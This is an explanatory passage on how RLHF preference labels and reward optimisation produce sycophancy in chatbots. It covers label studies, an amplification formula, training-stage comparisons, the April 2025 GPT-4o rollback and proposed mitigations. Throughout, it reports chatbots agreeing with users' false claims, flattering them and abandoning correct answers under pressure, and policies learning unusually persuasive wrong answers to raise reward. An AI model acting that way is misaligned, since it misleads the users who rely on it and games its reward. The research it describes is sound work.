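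Two evaluators that make different kinds of mistakes can also have the same average accuracy. The model described at the start of this section scored 82% by getting 90% of pairs right when the longer answer was better and 50% when it wasn't. A model that is right 82% of the time in both cases would have the same score. A policy trained on the first model's scores could probably raise them just by writing longer answers, but extra length alone would be much less likely to raise the second model's scores.

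## Following one bias from labels to behaviour: sycophancy

One bias Fein and colleagues could not correct was reward models' tendency to side with the user. Siding with the user is called sycophancy when the facts or good judgment support a different response. A chatbot is sycophantic if it praises a weak poem because the user wrote it, or drops a correct answer because the user objects.

Researchers have looked for sycophancy in preference labels, reward models, finished chatbots and users' reactions, so a developer can trace it from one step to the next. The labels favour agreement somewhat, and training can magnify a small preference. But the chatbots that researchers have tracked through training were already sycophantic before they were trained on any preference pairs.

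### What the labels reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

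This regression doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,787 in which the user made a claim. A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, this grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

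The table shows how often the chosen answer was more or less agreeable than the one it beat. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

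Two other language models used as graders found the same direction in all three datasets. But any two graders picked the same answer as more agreeable in only 54–61% of pairs, so the percentages are rough. Unlike the earlier regression, this comparison also doesn't control for length or other qualities.

The next table divides the pairs by the kind of claim. Each number is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

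| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, but not Arena, where the margin is largest for users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter. As the stakes rise from low to high, the margin also grows from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena, while it shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. But when Arena users made an invalid claim and had invited criticism, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

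Voters also dislike being contradicted when they are right. In 8.5% of Arena's pairs, only one of the two answers wrongly challenged the user, and that answer lost about three quarters of the time. The voters' choice is reasonable, but a reward model that can't tell whether the user is right may learn from these pairs never to contradict users.

Raters can also reward sycophancy because they don't notice the error. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed it. One answer explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user, and was picked from 4,096 attempts using a preference model to make it as persuasive as possible. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model for Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot from Anthropic, scored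 the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It also scored sycophantic answers higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time, probably because the sycophantic answers were more detailed as well as because they agreed with the user.

### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. They start from the formula given earlier for the best possible policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e to the power kr, where k = 1/β. A larger k therefore means stronger optimisation.

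Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The resulting change in how often the policy agrees is

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\ e^{kr}\right)}{\text{E}\left(e^{kr}\right)}$$

E is the average over the reference model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e to the power kr than the others. Training therefore increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model could already write.

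Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the reference model agrees with false claims 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. If k is 4, optimisation multiplies those odds by

$$e^{4 \times 0.5} = 7.4$$

and the policy agrees about 65% of the time. It would agree 29% of the time if k were 1, and 93% if k were 8. The starting point matters too. A reference model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7% with a k of 4, because it offers few agreeing answers to promote.

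The theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and a policy that reaches the optimum. The example also assumes that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. If scores vary within each group, the best-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose corrections score 0, 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5, and the other 10% are unusually persuasive and score 1.5. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and mild optimisation (a k of 0.5) reduces agreement from 20% to 19%. But a k of 4 raises it to 91%, because the policy learns to write the persuasive answers. A developer who compares only average scores would miss this increase.

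### Applying the theory to real labels

Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can create a score gap between the two kinds. For each dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report how often only the chosen answer agreed inappropriately and how often only the rejected answer did. In Arena, these were 10.9% and 8.8% of pairs, so people chose the inappropriate answer in 55% of the pairs that had exactly one. Putting each dataset's rates into the formula, with the same 20% starting point and a k of 4, gives a rough estimate of the effect it could have.

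| Labels | Wins for inappropriate agreement | Score gap | Agreement after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 62% | 0.50 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 47% |
| Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 37% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 21% |

So a preference that looks negligible in the labels could nearly double a policy's rate of agreement. The last column is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has trained policies on these three datasets to check it. The win rates also combine results from very different prompts, and the answers differed in other ways besides agreement.

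Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that keeps optimisation from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

where each m is the average of e to the power kr over answers of that kind. In the first example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the score gap and leaves the policy agreeing 20% of the time. In the example with persuasive answers, it is 0.93.

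The penalty is designed to change the policy as little as possible, so it doesn't remove sycophancy the reference model already had. It also requires a detector for agreement and a list of prompts containing false claims. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

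### What happens in actual training

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score for about 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so the overall effect of optimisation depends on the mix of prompts.

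Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chatbot deferred less often to users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their errors. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' errors and tailored its feedback to what they wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

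In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy was already present before preference training. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it shared the user's stated opinion, and how often it gave advice that flattered the user or avoided unwelcome guidance. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent after instruction tuning, then after preference training.

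| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Gives flattering or evasive advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged, for an average change of +0.3 points. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect on the advice test, where the base models scored 41–53% and the instruction-tuned versions scored 75–84%.

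The labels in these models' preference data still leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's hidden states that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. In all three model families, chosen answers lay further towards the agreeing end than rejected ones. But instruction tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and its examples were about as sycophantic on average.

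This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger chatbots wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, and their developers had already trained them on preferences. If those earlier labels favoured agreement, the small models could have learned the bias from the chatbots' text. None of the three families includes large models, and the result may not hold for models that developers optimise harder against a reward model.

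### Two kinds of sycophancy

Studies of where in training sycophancy begins disagree partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far ahead a model's own answer was before anyone made a suggestion and how much of that lead the suggestion removed.

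Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1 unit of log-probability, a fully trained model favours it by 3, and a user's suggestion of the wrong answer reduces both margins by 2. The base model changes its answer and the trained one doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Counting changed answers would make the base model look more sycophantic, when it only started with a smaller margin.

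In tests that measured certainty separately, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This habit probably comes from general text, where writers usually treat experts as more credible. Later training, however, made models more likely to give way in conversation. When the user simply objected to an answer, base models mostly kept it, while every later version dropped its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up answers they were confident in about as readily as ones they were unsure of.

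These results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose base models abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases, more often than the instruction-tuned versions did. The methods may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues let models write freely and used a series of increasingly strong rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use the same test and wording.

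### When users supply the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that the tests before release had not specifically measured sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

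The amplification formula illustrates how one extra signal could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement with a false claim, and that a reward based on thumbs ratings scores agreement 0.5 higher. With a k of 4 again, a policy that started at 20% agreement would fall to 7% under the existing reward alone. If the developer adds the thumbs reward at full weight, agreement scores 0.2 higher than corrections overall, and the policy rises to 36% agreement, even though the original preference data hasn't changed. Testing which version users like would not catch the problem, because the new reward was built to increase their approval.

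Users seem to like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that participants preferred the affirming chatbots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the chatbots did this even when the user's behaviour was unsafe or unethical. As the title indicates, people who talked to such chatbots became less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot.

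The ratings in any dataset built from users' approval therefore don't show whether the approved answer was good for the user, and more data won't solve this problem. It is worst when people ask about their own beliefs, conduct or work, and milder when they can quickly find out that an answer is wrong, as when they run a piece of code and it fails.

It may also matter who judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labels are more sycophantic when the judge also wrote the prompt, because that person is more likely to share any mistake in it. Arena votes and thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas most forum votes come from readers who didn't ask the question. Yang and colleagues found that Reddit pairs from SHP scored lower on their measure of sycophancy than either the instruction-tuning or the preference data of all three model families. This fits the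 suggestion, but people wrote the Reddit comments and chatbots wrote much of the other data, so the difference could come from who wrote the text rather than who judged it. A cleaner test would have independent annotators relabel a few thousand Arena pairs whose prompts contain a false claim.

Once a chatbot is in use, information about the user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Each model had the same training with and without the profile, so a developer who sees sycophancy only towards users with stored profiles should check the memory feature before the preference data.

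### Getting labels that don't reward agreement

Expert labels help where raters approve of a wrong answer because they can't see that it is wrong. To estimate the possible gain, Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal one that always prefers the truth. Each model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a chatbot told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal model. The ideal model chose some sycophantic answers because a few prompts produced no truthful ones. Real experts would fall somewhere between the two. They cost too much to label everything, so it makes sense to send them the pairs in which a user states a factual belief and the answers disagree about it.

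Sycophancy can also be reduced without new labels. Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model but began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned to detect truthful answers, but didn't always score them higher unless the user had asked for the truth.

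Developers could also ask users for a second rating after they have had time to reflect or see how the advice worked out. A user might like being told that their angry email to a colleague is justified, then think differently a week after sending it. None of the studies above tests this. A developer could ask a random sample of users to rate the same pair of answers immediately and again a week later, and check whether the share choosing the more agreeable answer falls. Many users won't return, and the advice may have worked better for those who do, so the second ratings would also need to be checked for bias.

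Developers can also consider whether the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in a dataset and changing the weights where the agreeing answer is preferred for the wrong reason. For factual questions, a developer can also build mirrored preference pairs. In one prompt, the user asks which country grew the most rice in 2020 and says they think it was China, which is correct. In the other, they say they think it was India. Both prompts have the same two answers, "China" and "India", and "China" is the chosen answer in both. The chosen answer agrees with the user in one pair and contradicts them in the other, so agreement no longer predicts the label and the reward model has to use factual information about rice production.

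Mirrored pairs don't work for opinions, taste or people's views of themselves, where there may be no correct answer to hold fixed. Developers sometimes use AI labels here, but the instructions given to the AI can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 agreeable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Without being asked to, the model wrote instructions for "social harmony" that favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect, so the wording of a particular instruction matters more than the use of an AI judge.

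Whichever method developers use, they should measure how often the chatbot disputes true claims as well as how often it agrees with false ones. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and a chatbot agrees with 40% of the false claims and disputes 5% of the true ones. It responds wrongly to 12% of all claims. If retraining cuts agreement with false claims to 20% but raises disputes of true ones to 25%, the chatbot will do much better on a test for sycophancy, but its share of wrong responses will double to 24%.
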